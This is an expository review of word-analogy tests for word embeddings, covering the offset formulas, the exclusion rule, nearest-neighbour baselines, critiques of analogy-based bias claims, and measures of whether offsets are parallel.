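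If the four words formed an exact parallelogram, y would coincide with d and the rule would make no difference. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, argues on similar grounds that embeddings which really encoded analogies as offsets would not need the rule. The rule has some justification, since, as Linzen remarks, anyone who understands the task would also refuse to answer "king". But the program rejects "king" because a line of code excludes it, so the rejection isn't evidence about the geometry of the vectors.

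### Right answers that the exclusion rule forbids

Sometimes the correct answer is one of the input words. BATS contains questions like snow:white::sugar:?, where the rule excludes the correct answer, white, because it is also b. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that this affects several BATS relations, including those linking countries to languages and animals to their shelters. The same problem arises with Singapore, which is both a country and its capital, and with *split*, whose past tense is also *split*. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, list these cases and note that word2vec and gensim, a widely used Python library for embeddings, both apply the rule by default.

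Their main concern is that researchers and journalists have often misused the test by posing questions like man:doctor::woman:? and treating the result as evidence of gender bias. With vectors trained on Google News, the offset method returns *gynecologist* for this question, and *nurse* if *he* and *she* replace *man* and *woman*. But the method excludes input words, so it could not have returned *doctor* with any embedding, however unbiased. When Nissim and colleagues removed this rule, the method returned *doctor* for both questions. That isn't evidence of fairness either, because without the rule the method returns an input word for most questions on any subject. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, and object only to using analogies to demonstrate them.

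### Multiplying the similarities

The offset method adds and subtracts cosines, so one large cosine can outweigh two smaller, more informative ones. Levy and Goldberg's example is London:England::Baghdad:?, which the method answers with Mosul, a large Iraqi city. They computed it with embeddings and with sparse vectors, which have one number for each combination of neighbouring word and position. Each number measures how much more often than chance that word occurs there, and is zero if it occurs less often. In the sparse vectors, Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is (0.049 against 0.031), as one country should be to another. But Mosul is more similar to Baghdad (0.244 against 0.206), and this larger gap gives it the higher total after similarity to London is subtracted (0.244 against 0.217).

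Their alternative, 3CosMul, picks the word with the highest value of

cos(x, b) × cos(x, c) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. Multiplying is the same as adding logarithms, so what counts is the ratio between two candidates' similarities instead of the difference. Iraq is 1.6 times as similar to England as Mosul is, while Mosul is only 1.2 times as similar to Baghdad as Iraq is. Iraq now wins by 0.259 to 0.236.

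The formula can fail with negative cosines, because two of them multiply to a positive number. Sparse vectors of this kind have no negative cosines but embeddings do, so for embeddings Levy and Goldberg say to replace each cosine with (cos + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1. This shift loses some of the formula's benefit, because it moves small cosines towards 0.5 and shrinks the ratios between them. For the embedding version of the Baghdad question, Levy and Goldberg report scores of 0.736 for Iraq and 0.691 for Mosul, but these follow from the unshifted cosines. With the shift, Mosul scores 0.87 and Iraq 0.83, so the wrong answer ranks first again. The shift may be one reason why 3CosMul helped skip-gram less than it helped the sparse vectors. On the Google set, skip-gram rose from 62.7% to 66.7% and the sparse vectors from 45.1% to 68.2%.

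On other test sets, the choice of formula may hardly matter. Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017), in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, built a set of 61,250 medical questions and found that 3CosAdd, 3CosMul and a direction-only formula often differed by one or two correct answers. But accuracy was below 10% for most relations, which left little room for the formulas to differ.

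### Comparing directions only

If an analogy means that two offsets point the same way, a program can test for that directly. PairDirection, the name Levy and Goldberg gave this method, returns the word with the highest

cos(x − c, b − a).

Drozd and colleagues call this method PairDistance, although it ignores distance. In the five-word example, queen scores 0.98, woman 0.18, man −0.04 and prince −0.92. King has no score because king − king is a vector of zeros, which has no direction.

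PairDirection works badly in a full vocabulary because any word that lies in the female direction from king will score well, even if it is unrelated to royalty. Skip-gram's score on the Google set dropped from 62.7% with 3CosAdd to 14.5% with PairDirection.

A 2016 study of gender bias by Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the directions of vector offsets, but gave a score of zero to any pair of words more than a fixed distance apart. They set the limit at 1, which for vectors of length 1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.5 between the two words.

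### Learning the relation from many pairs

All the formulas so far take the relation from a single example, which can be misleading. *Queen* is also the name of a rock band, so its vector differs from that of *king* in ways that have nothing to do with sex. Rogers and colleagues kept c fixed as *marry* and tried ten example pairs of the form verb:re-verb. The answer was *fiancée* with acquire:reacquire, *betrothed* with tell:retell, and *marries* with appear:reappear. Only apply:reapply gave the correct answer, *remarry*.

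Drozd and colleagues proposed two methods that use a whole list of pairs with the same relation. 3CosAvg replaces b − a by the average offset and returns the word with the highest

cos(x, c + mean(b) − mean(a)),

where the means run over all the example pairs. (The published formula has the two means the other way round, which would move c in the wrong direction.) Peculiarities of individual words tend to cancel in the average, while anything the pairs share remains.

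Their other method, LRCos, doesn't use an offset. It turns "what is to France as Tokyo is to Japan?" into "which word belongs to the same class as Tokyo and is closest to France?" The program trains a classifier by logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the probability that an item belongs to a class. The positive examples are the b words in the list (Tokyo, Beijing and so on). The negative examples are the a words (Japan, China) and an equal number of random words from the vocabulary. Each candidate's score is then

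P(x is in the class of b words) × cos(x, c).

Drozd and colleagues kept the answers out of the training data by setting aside two of the 50 pairs in a BATS relation as questions and training on the other 48, then repeating this with other pairs. They also used Russian noun cases to test how many pairs the methods need, and accuracy levelled off at about 50 pairs.

LRCos scored 47.7% on BATS with skip-gram vectors, while the best 3CosAdd average for any embedding tested was 28.1%. The gains varied across relations. Drozd and colleagues concluded that a low 3CosAdd score doesn't show that an embedding lacks a relation, since another method may recover it. They also noted that a trained method might be too good at ignoring noise to serve as a benchmark.

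Neither 3CosAvg nor LRCos depends on which a goes with which b. If someone scrambled the list so that Paris went with Japan and Tokyo with France, the two means and the classifier's training examples would be the same. The program learns from the example pairs only what distinguishes capitals from countries in general. It picks Paris over the other capitals because Paris is close to France, which is attributional similarity again. A high score with either method is therefore good evidence that an embedding separates two classes of words and puts partners near each other, but weaker evidence that each pair has the same offset.

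### Choice questions, graded pairs and sentences

In a choice question each option supplies both c and d, so the program doesn't need to search the vocabulary or bar any words. It computes

cos(b − a, d − c)

for each option and picks the highest. For mason:stone it compares stone − mason with chalk − teacher, wood − carpenter and the rest. This is PairDirection again, but its main weakness matters much less here, because the people who wrote the options have already chosen words that belong together. 3CosAvg and LRCos don't suit this format, since an exam question gives only one example pair.

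For the SemEval pairs, the program scores how well a pair c:d fits a relation that has a few prototype pairs. In an example from Levy and Goldberg, the prototypes are king:crown and police:badge and the pair to score is wife:ring. The program computes cos(b − a + c, d) once with each prototype as a:b and averages the results:

score(wife:ring) = ½ [cos(crown − king + wife, ring) + cos(badge − police + wife, ring)].

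It then ranks all the pairs in the relation by their scores.

Mikolov and colleagues reported using this formula for their 2013 SemEval results, but Levy and Goldberg found through their own trials and correspondence that the results came from PairDirection. In Levy and Goldberg's tests, skip-gram agreed with the workers on the best and worst pairs 38.5% of the time with the published formula and 44.8% with PairDirection.

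The three-cosine version suggests why. The published formula ranks a supplied pair c:d by cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c). The last term is the similarity between the pair's two words, which is the same in either order and does not measure the relation. With man:woman as the prototype and the invented vectors above, the published formula gives king:queen 0.94, but it still gives king:prince 0.86 and the reversed pair queen:king 0.77. PairDirection gives them 0.98, −0.92 and −0.98. Anyone comparing SemEval results needs to know which formula produced them and which pairs went into the average, because Schluter describes a version that averages over the other pairs in the list instead of the prototypes.

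The same arithmetic applies to anything with a vector. Zhu and de Melo (2020), in *Sentence Analogies*, applied it to whole sentences by putting the words of Google pairs into templates, such as "They are going down to Chandler when they get cold" and the same sentence with Arizona in place of Chandler. When they represented each sentence by the average of its GloVe vectors, 3CosAdd scored 81.9% with the exclusion rule and 40.9% without it. They attribute this to a and b being so alike that cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) is close to zero for most candidates, so cos(x, c) decides the answer.

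### Settings to fix and report

**Vocabulary size.** A smaller vocabulary makes the test easier. An older version of gensim's scoring function, *Word2Vec.accuracy*, by default keeps only the first 30,000 words and ignores every question that contains any other word. The limit can also change individual answers. Nissim and colleagues ran man:doctor::woman:? through Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula with different limits and got *nurse* with the 25,000 most frequent words, *midwife* with 50,000 and *gynecologist* with 100,000. *Gynecologist* was word number 51,839, so the original study's limit of 50,000 narrowly excluded it.

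**Normalisation.** Cosine ignores the length of the candidate's vector, but the lengths of a, b and c affect y. If the program skips the first step, the ranking depends on

|b| cos(x, b) − |a| cos(x, a) + |c| cos(x, c),

so whichever input word has the longest vector counts most. Schluter measured GloVe vectors with 300 dimensions and found an average length of 4.97 and a variance of 1.47, so the lengths differ a good deal. Without normalisation their score on the Google set fell from 71.9% to 65.3%, and that of 50-dimensional vectors fell from 46.2% to 20.6%. Schluter regards normalisation as a distortion that discards information and flatters the embeddings. It can equally well be a deliberate choice to test only the directions of the vectors, but then the score describes the normalised vectors, and someone who uses the raw ones in other software shouldn't rely on it.

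The scoring program that comes with word2vec, *compute accuracy*, converts the question words to capitals and uses the first vocabulary entry that matches. *Turkey* and *turkey* then become the same string, and if the file lists words by frequency, the program uses the vector for the more common spelling. The gensim function cuts the vocabulary to 30,000 entries before it merges upper and lower case, so words that appear in both forms take up two places and fewer than 30,000 distinct candidates remain.

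**Missing words.** When a question contains a word that has no vector, a tester can skip the question, count it as an error, or substitute another vector. Schluter gave every unknown word the average of all the vectors, which keeps the question in the test but provides little information about the missing word. Newman-Griffis and colleagues represented each multiword medical term by the average of its words' vectors, leaving out any word that was not in the vocabulary. If *parathyroid* is missing, *parathyroid hypertensive factor* becomes the average of *hypertensive* and *factor*, which is not quite the same term. Missing words can affect many questions. Levy and Goldberg dropped 882 of the 8,000 Microsoft questions, but only 286 of the 19,544 Google ones.

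Two different words almost never have exactly the same cosine with y unless they share a vector, as they do when every unknown word gets the average vector. When words tie for the highest cosine, many programs return whichever comes first in the embedding file, usually the most frequent one. It is fairer to give 1/k of a point when the right answer ties with k − 1 others, since a random pick among the k words would earn that on average.

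**Several right answers.** Besides accepting any word on a list, as BATS does, a tester can look further down the ranking. Rogers and colleagues reported how often a right answer was among the top three or top five. For questions with several right answers, Newman-Griffis and colleagues recommend two measures, reciprocal rank and average precision. Suppose the question is flu:nausea::fever:? and the accepted answers, *cough* and *light-headedness*, come second and fifth in the ranking. Ordinary accuracy gives 0. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first right answer, here 1/2. Average precision takes account of every right answer. It takes the proportion of right answers down to each one's position, here 1/2 and 2/5, and averages them to give 0.45. The tester then averages either measure over all the questions. Newman-Griffis and colleagues add that both measures work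 without the exclusion rule, because an input word at the top of the ranking only pushes the right answers down a place instead of making the whole question fail.

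## Checking a score against simple baselines

A score of 60% on the Google set is hard to interpret without knowing what the same vectors would score if the program ignored part of each question. Random guessing is a useless baseline because it almost never succeeds with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. A more demanding baseline follows the same steps but without the information the offset is supposed to supply. If it scores nearly as well, the offset contributed little to the original score.

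### Leaving words out of the question

Linzen designed several controls of this kind and ran them on the Google set. Linzen trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages to make three sets of vectors, which differed only in whether the context window was two, five or ten words on either side. The table shows three of the controls for the question Athens:Greece::Oslo:?, where the right answer is Norway. All of them keep the exclusion rule.

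| Procedure | The program returns the word closest to | What it means if this also finds Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Offset method | Greece − Athens + Oslo | |
| Drop a | Greece + Oslo | Norway is similar to both words, and the program needs no offset |
| Drop a and b (nearest-neighbour baseline) | Oslo | Norway is Oslo's nearest neighbour |
| Reverse the offset | Athens − Greece + Oslo | The offset is so small that even its opposite doesn't change the answer |

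With the five-word window, the offset method's accuracy ranged from 13% to 90% across the 14 categories. It beat the controls in all of them, but by widely varying margins. On plurals, the nearest-neighbour baseline got 70% right, and Rogers and colleagues put the offset method's advantage at only about ten points. Even the reversed offset got 45%. For a question like banana:bananas::car:?, the program usually finds *cars* because it is the word closest to *car*. The plural questions therefore mostly measure whether a noun lies close to its plural, which is attributional similarity. The offset still has some effect, since reversing it lowered accuracy by 25 points compared with leaving it out.

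The nearest-neighbour baseline did badly on superlatives such as easy:easiest, so the offset method's successes there are better evidence. Dropping only a from the calculation gives a control between that baseline and the full offset method. The word b still indicates the kind of word to look for, in this case a country, and with it the program beat the nearest-neighbour baseline in ten of the 14 categories. Only the offset method's gains over this control depend on subtracting a.

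### Turning the questions around

Linzen's other check was to reverse each question, so that Athens:Greece::Oslo:? became Greece:Athens::Norway:?. If the test measured only whether offsets agree, this would not change accuracy. For the original question, a:b::c:?, the prediction differs from the answer by (b − a + c) − d. For the reversed question, b:a::d:?, it differs by (a − b + d) − c, which is the same vector with the opposite sign. The prediction is equally far from the right answer in both directions, so a difference in accuracy has to come from the other words around the two answers or, to a small extent, from using angles instead of distances.

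Accuracy fell in most categories when the questions were reversed, by 11 points on average. The largest fall was for American cities, from 69% to 17%. Linzen attributes this to many cities sharing a state, which makes the offsets from cities to their states unlikely to be equal. That cannot be the whole explanation, because unequal offsets put the predicted vector equally far from the right answer in both directions. Accuracy also fell for common capitals, from 90% to 53%, although each country has only one capital. Competition between answers probably matters more. Few states are plausible when the question is which state Stockton is in, but many cities are plausible when the question is reversed to find a city in California, and only Stockton counts as correct.

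Across the 14 categories, changes in the offset method's accuracy correlated with changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline at 0.72. With so few categories, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, so the link is real but its strength is uncertain. The correlation supports Linzen's conclusion that a score on this set reflects both how consistent the offsets are and how likely d is to be the nearest neighbour of c.

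### Three windows, three margins

The three sets of vectors had similar overall scores, but the baselines accounted for different amounts of them.

| Window (words on either side) | Offset method | Drop a | Drop a and b | Gain over dropping a | Gain over dropping both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% | 41 points | 42 points |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% | 29 points | 36 points |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% | 26 points | 33 points |

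The vectors trained with a narrow window had the lowest overall score but the largest gains over the baselines, and Linzen concludes that they offer the most evidence of consistent offsets. The baselines are probably weaker there for the reason behind the Hogwarts example. With a narrow window, a word's neighbours tend to be words of the same kind, so Oslo is near other cities, while a wide window brings in words from the same topic, such as Norway.

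Gains in points are hard to compare, however, because a baseline that already solves a quarter of the questions leaves less room for improvement. If the offset method also solves every question that the nearest-neighbour baseline solves, then with a window of two it solves about 47% of the questions that the baseline misses, compared with 47% for a window of five and 44% for ten, so window size makes little difference. Measured the same way against the version that drops *a*, the figures are 47%, 42% and 38%. The narrow window still does best in that comparison, but its lead is smaller than the raw gains suggest.

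Vectors with similar total scores also scored differently on individual categories. Vectors from the narrow window scored 70% on third-person verb forms (decrease:decreases), compared with 44% for those from the widest window. On American cities, the narrow-window vectors scored 42% and the widest-window vectors 68%.

### Allowing the input words as answers

Another check is to switch off the exclusion rule. When Linzen did this, the nearest word was c in 93% of questions, b in 5% and a in none. All the other words in the vocabulary, including the right answer, together accounted for at most 2%.

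Other embeddings lose less, but the drop is still large. Nissim and colleagues found that accuracy on the Google set fell from 74% to 21% with the Google News vectors. With 3CosMul, which multiplies the cosines, it fell only from 75% to 47%. Rogers and colleagues measured a fall from 26.1% to 6.0% for GloVe on BATS. LRCos, which combines a trained classifier with similarity to c, stayed at about 44%, presumably because c seldom belongs to the class the classifier has learned to recognize.

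Excluding the input words from the possible answers can also change which vectors score best. In Schluter's tests of GloVe on the Google set, vectors with 50, 100 and 300 dimensions scored 46.2%, 63.2% and 71.9% with this rule. Without it they scored 30.4%, 33.5% and 19.4%, so the longest vectors went from first place to last. When the program wrongly returned an input word, it was c, the third word in the question, 99% of the time.

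Turning normalisation off while keeping the rule, as Schluter did, also changes the score, and the effect of each setting depends on the other. Without the rule, the 300-dimensional vectors scored higher unnormalised (25.9%) than normalised (19.4%), but with the rule they scored higher normalised. A single published score may therefore depend on two settings that the reader doesn't know about.

### Closeness to the right answer

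Linzen's baselines suggest that the offset method needs d to be near c. Rogers and colleagues tested this directly by sorting the BATS questions into ten bands by the cosine between c and d. They used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire and 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and applied the exclusion rule to both. The table combines the ten bands into five.

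| Cosine between c and d | GloVe: share of questions | GloVe: accuracy | word2vec: share of questions | word2vec: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 20% | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 27% | 10% | 27% | 2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 30% | 23% | 35% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20% | 67% | 28% | 65% |
| Above 0.8 | 3% | 86% | 2% | 84% |

Questions where the cosine between c and the correct answer is at least 0.6 make up less than a quarter of the set for GloVe but about 62% of its correct answers. For word2vec they make up 30% of the set and about 75% of the correct answers. The method rarely finds an answer that is far from c, even when the relation is clear to a person.

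3CosMul shows the same dependence as the offset method, and the accuracy of LRCos on GloVe rises from 2% in the lowest of the original bands to 89% in the highest. This is expected, because all three formulas include cos(x, c), which lowers the score of an answer far from c. LRCos does better than the offset method in the middle of the range. Where c and d have a cosine between 0.3 and 0.4, it gets 37% right, compared with 12% for the offset method.

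These figures can't separate the effect of closeness from the effect of the kind of relation. Inflected forms of the same word tend to be close together and are also the easiest part of BATS, so some of the rise may come from the relation being regular. Closeness also doesn't show whether the offsets agree, because short offsets can still point in a consistent direction.

Rogers and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher when the answer d was in a crowded part of the space, the opposite of what they expected. They measured crowding by the cosine between d and its fifth-nearest neighbour. With GloVe, accuracy was 11% when that cosine was between 0.4 and 0.5, and 44% when it was between 0.6 and 0.7. A possible explanation is that a word with many close neighbours is more likely to have its partner c among them, so the crowding measure partly reflects how close c and d are. Until someone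 separates the two effects, explanations of the reversed questions that rely on crowding remain tentative.

They conclude that an analogy score shows the extent to which an embedding happens to place words next to the partners that the test's makers chose. A word's synonyms, opposites and derived forms can't all be its nearest neighbours, so an embedding that did well on all the relations in BATS by this method would be strange.

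### A stricter baseline and a measure in bits

The nearest-neighbour baseline uses only c, but the answer can also be close to b. In banana:yellow::sky:?, *blue* is a near neighbour of *yellow*, and the program may find it without using the relation between bananas and their colour. To cover both cases, Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, ranked the vocabulary by similarity to b and again by similarity to c, and took whichever ranking put d higher. The ranking by b put d higher in 16–18% of their questions.

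They scored each question by reciprocal rank and defined the gain as the offset method's score minus the baseline's. Over 152,251 questions pooled from the Google, Microsoft, SemEval and BATS sets, the average gain was 0.165. It was 0.420 for names such as countries and capitals, 0.345 for inflection, 0.106 for word formation, and zero for other relations of meaning. No program could use this baseline to answer questions, because choosing the better ranking requires knowing the answer, d. The baseline is therefore a harsh standard, so a gain of zero doesn't prove that the offset was useless.

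Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, measured the same thing in bits, treating each question as a guessing game with two hints, the similarity of d to c and the example pair a:b. Singling out one word from a vocabulary of 400,000 takes log₂(400,000), or 18.6 bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. If d is ranked at position o, Montalvão estimates that the program is in effect choosing among 2o − 1 equally likely words, since d should on average be in the middle of them. The estimate for a set of questions is the average of the logarithms of these counts, with a small correction for bias.

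For GloVe on the Google set, the first hint provided 15.3 bits and the example pair 1.8. On the dictionary relations in BATS, the pair provided −1.0 bits, so using it doubled the number of candidates. Montalvão concludes that closeness matters far more than analogy. But each bit also doubles the chance of a right answer, so the pair's 1.8 bits on the Google set multiplied that chance by about 3.5. Much of the first hint's contribution comes from ruling out hundreds of thousands of unrelated words. The pair's contribution also varies greatly by category. It raised Montalvão's estimate of accuracy from 1.3% to 46.6% (5.1 bits) for superlatives, but only from 42.4% to 59.5% (0.5 bits) for plurals.

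### What training does and doesn't require

Schluter questions the more basic assumption that good embeddings should have parallel offsets at all. Skip-gram and GloVe learn from the contexts in which words occur. This tends to place *Dane* near *Frenchman* and *Danish* near *French*, but in Schluter's view it does not make the offset from *Danish* to *Dane* match the one from *French* to *Frenchman*. Swapping the vectors of *Dane* and *Frenchman* would leave the average similarity among words for nationalities unchanged, because the group would contain the same vectors. But a program that had answered Spanish:Spaniard::Danish:? with *Dane* would now return *Frenchman*. Schluter concludes that unless a training method builds analogies in, they come out right only by chance.

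The argument shows that good similarity within groups of words does not guarantee good analogies, but its conclusion about chance goes too far. Swapping the vectors for *Dane* and *Frenchman* would make the embedding worse at its training task, because *Dane* would get a vector suited to predicting *Paris* and *Frenchman* one suited to predicting *Copenhagen*. Training therefore constrains which vector goes with which word. Whether that is enough to produce consistent offsets depends on the statistics of the text.

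Schluter also warns against the common pictures in which neatly parallel lines join countries to their capitals. Researchers make these pictures with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most and plots the points along the first two. If the points form a cluster of countries and a cluster of capitals, much of the variation is the gap between the clusters. The lines across that gap will then look roughly parallel, even if some of the capitals are matched to the wrong countries. If researchers instead apply the technique to the whole vocabulary, even truly parallel offsets may not look parallel, so neither kind of picture can replace a baseline.

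### What the baselines leave standing

The obvious reply to Linzen is that the offset method always beat the baselines. This rules out the simplest sceptical explanation, that the program only ever returns the nearest neighbour of c. If it did, the example pair would make no difference, and the method would do no better than the baseline on superlatives.

The full method's gain over the version without *a* supports less of the original claim than it may seem to. With the five-word window, the version without *a* scored 31% and the full method 60%, so about half of the score was available without computing any offset. The gain shows that subtracting *a* and adding *b* moves the search in a useful direction, but not that each pair has the same offset. As with 3CosAvg and LRCos, a shared difference between two classes of words plus closeness between partners is enough. Even a mismatched example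 such as Athens:Japan could move Oslo into the region of countries, where Norway would often be the nearest word.

To find out whether the pairing itself matters, researchers have to compare offsets directly, as *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) does. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) accepts its evidence that embeddings encode regular directions beyond similarity, but argues that the standard test is not a useful measure. Both can be true, because a poor test can still give a high score to vectors that do encode such directions.

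### Programmer and homemaker

These problems also mattered outside the evaluation of embeddings. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* from an analogy completed by the Google News vectors. They also reported that the vectors complete father:doctor::mother:? with *nurse*. They presented these answers as signs of sexism that the vectors had absorbed from news text, and warned that software using the vectors could amplify it. For example, a search engine using vectors that place *computer programmer* closer to *John* than to *Mary* might rank John's page higher than Mary's if the pages are otherwise identical.

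The answer *homemaker* comes from the offset method with the exclusion rule, which rules out *computer programmer* as an answer. When Nissim and colleagues lifted the rule, the program returned *computer programmer*. As with the doctor question, neither answer is informative alone. The published answer shows only that *homemaker* was the best match among the remaining words. One could test whether the offset from *man* to *woman* brought it to the top by comparing the ranking with the nearest neighbours of *computer programmer* and with the answers to the opposite question, woman:computer programmer::man:?.

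Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula, which compares directions, takes only the pair she:he and searches for other pairs that match it, so the researcher doesn't choose the occupation. It produced queen:king and sister:brother, but also sewing:carpentry and nurse:surgeon, and at least five of ten crowd workers judged pairs like the last two to be stereotypes. It didn't produce the pair in the paper's title, homemaker:computer programmer. *Computer programmer* was word 57,255 in the vocabulary, so the 50,000-word limit excluded it, along with *gynecologist*. When Nissim and colleagues removed the limit, the formula matched *computer programmer* with *schoolteacher*.

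The result also depends on the formula's limit on the distance between the two words of a pair. For man:doctor::woman:?, with 50,000 words, the original limit of 1 gives *midwife*, but 0.8 gives *doctors*, 0.9 gives *nurse* and 1.2 gives *woman*. There are no correct answers for tuning the limit, so a researcher could choose any of these values. The relation is also ambiguous, because the program may be finding a doctor for women instead of a typical job for a woman. Several of the top ten answers from the offset method, such as *gynecologist* and *obstetrician*, are doctors whose patients are women, and man:doctor::dog:? gives *veterinarian* when the rule is off.

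Researchers looking for bias can easily seem to find it. The first version of a paper by Manzini and colleagues reported black:criminal::caucasian:police as evidence of racial bias. Nissim and colleagues discovered that the question had accidentally been reversed. The program had given *police* as the answer to caucasian:criminal::black:?, which supported the opposite of the published claim. Manzini and colleagues corrected the mistake in later versions, but Nissim and colleagues still could not reproduce four of the six analogies in the third. When they reran that version's questions without the exclusion rule, the reported words' average ranks ranged from third to 7,172nd. These ranks are a reconstruction, because Manzini and colleagues' paper was unclear about which formula it used.

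None of this shows that the embeddings are free of bias. Some of the evidence in the 2016 paper doesn't depend on analogy questions or the exclusion rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues ordered occupations along the direction from *he* to *she*, and found *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* at the *he* end and *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* at the *she* end. This ordering covers every occupation in the list, whereas an analogy question shows only the word that ranked first.

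### Analogy scores and other language tasks

People usually choose an embedding for a task other than solving analogies, such as classifying documents, and may take a high analogy score as a sign that it will do well there. Similarly, after Bolukbasi and colleagues altered the Google News vectors to remove gender stereotypes, they cited the altered vectors' continued ability to solve analogies as a sign that the vectors had kept their useful properties.

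The evidence for this assumption is weak. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, reviewed tests that compare cosines with people's ratings of how similar two words are. Two studies from 2015 had found no strong correlation between scores on such tests and performance in text classification, parsing and sentiment analysis. In those studies, a machine-learning program took the word vectors as input and learned how much weight to give each dimension. Such a program can ignore unhelpful dimensions, while a cosine always includes all of them.

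Faruqui and colleagues extend this conclusion to analogy tests because the offset method only adds and subtracts similarities. They are right about the algebra, but it doesn't show that the conclusion applies to analogy tests. A similarity test checks whether the cosines rank a few hundred word pairs in the same order as people do, while an analogy question depends on which of tens of thousands of words ranks first. Two embeddings could score equally well on one test and differently on the other, so the correlation between analogy scores and performance in other tasks has to be measured separately.

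Some weaknesses of cosine similarity carry over to analogy tests. Faruqui and colleagues describe "hubs", which are words close to many others, and an effect of word frequency on which words are neighbours. If a word has frequency rank r, its 1,000 nearest neighbours have an average frequency rank of about 1,000 × r^0.17, which is about 2,200 for the 100th most frequent word and 4,800 for the 10,000th. Common words therefore tend to have more common neighbours, regardless of meaning, and an analogy question may be easier because c and d are about equally common.

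Linzen's results for three window sizes suggest that a single correlation between analogy scores and performance on other tasks would be misleading. The narrow window did better on verb forms and the wide one on American cities, and information about verb forms is probably more useful to a parser. Faruqui and colleagues recommend testing embeddings on the task they will be used for, and accept that different embeddings will suit different tasks. They also warn against adjusting the training settings until the test score improves, because the settings then fit the particular questions. A tester who tunes on analogies should keep some word pairs aside for the final score.

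### Controls to report

Anyone who publishes an analogy score can make it much easier to interpret by adding the following for each category of questions:

- The score of the nearest-neighbour baseline and of the version that drops only a, computed from the same vectors under the same exclusion rule. Next to them belongs the offset method's accuracy on the questions that the nearest-neighbour baseline misses.
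- The score without the exclusion rule, with the percentage of questions for which the program returned c and the percentage for which it returned b.
- The offset method's score and the nearest-neighbour baseline's on reversed questions. Where that baseline is high, as with plurals, the score with the offset reversed is also worth giving.
- Accuracy by the cosine between c and d, at least for a low, a middle and a high band.
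- The formula, whether the program normalised the vectors, the size of the vocabulary, and the number of questions it answered.
- For questions with several right answers, the full list of accepted answers and a measure based on rank, as Newman-Griffis and colleagues advise.
- Performance on the task for which the vectors are meant, if there is one.

A single analogy offered as evidence of bias needs its own controls: the first ten answers in order, the words nearest to c, and the answers to the same question with a and c swapped.

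## Measuring whether offsets are parallel

To check whether every pair in a relation has the same offset, a tester can take two known pairs, such as France:Paris and China:Beijing, and compute cos(b − a, d − c) directly, as in a choice question, without asking for a fourth word. Reversing every pair often lowered the scores in Linzen's tests, but it doesn't change this cosine, because both offsets change sign. The hard part is deciding how high the cosine has to be to count as evidence of a relation.

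### Three parts of an analogy score

In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Louis Fournier, Emmanuel Dupoux and Ewan Dunbar split the offset method's score into three parts. Apart from a scaling factor, the score of the right answer d is

(c + b − a) · d = c · d + (b − a) · (d − c) + (b − a) · c.

The first part measures how close c and d are. The second measures how well the two offsets agree, which is what the test is meant to check. The third doesn't contain d, so it is the same for every candidate and can't affect the ranking. The parts for man:woman::king:?, using the invented vectors from the earlier example, are as follows.

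| Candidate x | Closeness to king | Agreement of offsets | Constant part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.000 | 0 | −0.012 | 0.988 |
| queen | 0.860 | 0.104 | −0.012 | 0.952 |
| prince | 0.940 | −0.064 | −0.012 | 0.864 |

For normalised vectors, d (queen) can outrank c (king) only if the agreement of the offsets is greater than 1 − cos(c, d), which is how much less similar d is to c than c is to itself. Here the agreement is 0.104 and 1 − cos(c, d) is 0.140, so king outranks queen on closeness alone.

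The two offsets are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98, so the literal answer is wrong only because their lengths differ (0.20 and 0.53). Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, argue that trapezoids, with parallel sides of unequal length, describe analogies better than parallelograms do. They picked out 984 sets of four words whose co-occurrence counts predicted parallel offsets. The counts also predicted offsets of nearly equal length for only 210 of these sets.

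In real embeddings, the direction of the offsets is usually a bigger problem than their length. Fournier and colleagues computed the three parts for all 40 BATS relations with the word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The closeness of c and d was large compared with the other parts, while the agreement of the offsets was positive in every relation but almost always smaller. They also found that the offsets in a relation have similar lengths and are about as long as the word vectors, so they reject the suggestion by Rogers and colleagues and by Schluter that real offsets are too short. If two offsets are equally long and the word vectors are normalised, the condition above reduces to a cosine of more than 0.5 between the offsets, or an angle of less than 60 degrees. The average cosine was below 0.3 even for the best group of relations.

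Fournier and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using the standard test and stop training embeddings to do well on it. Embeddings can pass because the words in each pair are close together, whether or not the offsets are parallel, and they can fail even when the offsets are closer to parallel than expected by chance.

### Concentration and pairing

They propose two measures in its place. Both start by scaling the offset of each pair in a relation to length 1:

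o_i = (b_i − a_i) / |b_i − a_i|.

The offset concentration score, or OCS, is the average cosine between the offsets of different pairs. For N pairs,

OCS = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} o_i · o_j.

A set of word pairs can have a high OCS even when the words in each pair have no link to each other. Suppose France is at (0, 0) and China at (0, 1), and each capital lies ten units to the right of its country. Both offsets are (10, 0), so their cosine is 1. If the capitals are swapped, France:Beijing has the offset (10, 1) and China:Paris has (10, −1), and their cosine is still 0.98. The gap between countries and capitals keeps the cosine high, and it also makes lines from countries to mismatched capitals look parallel in pictures.

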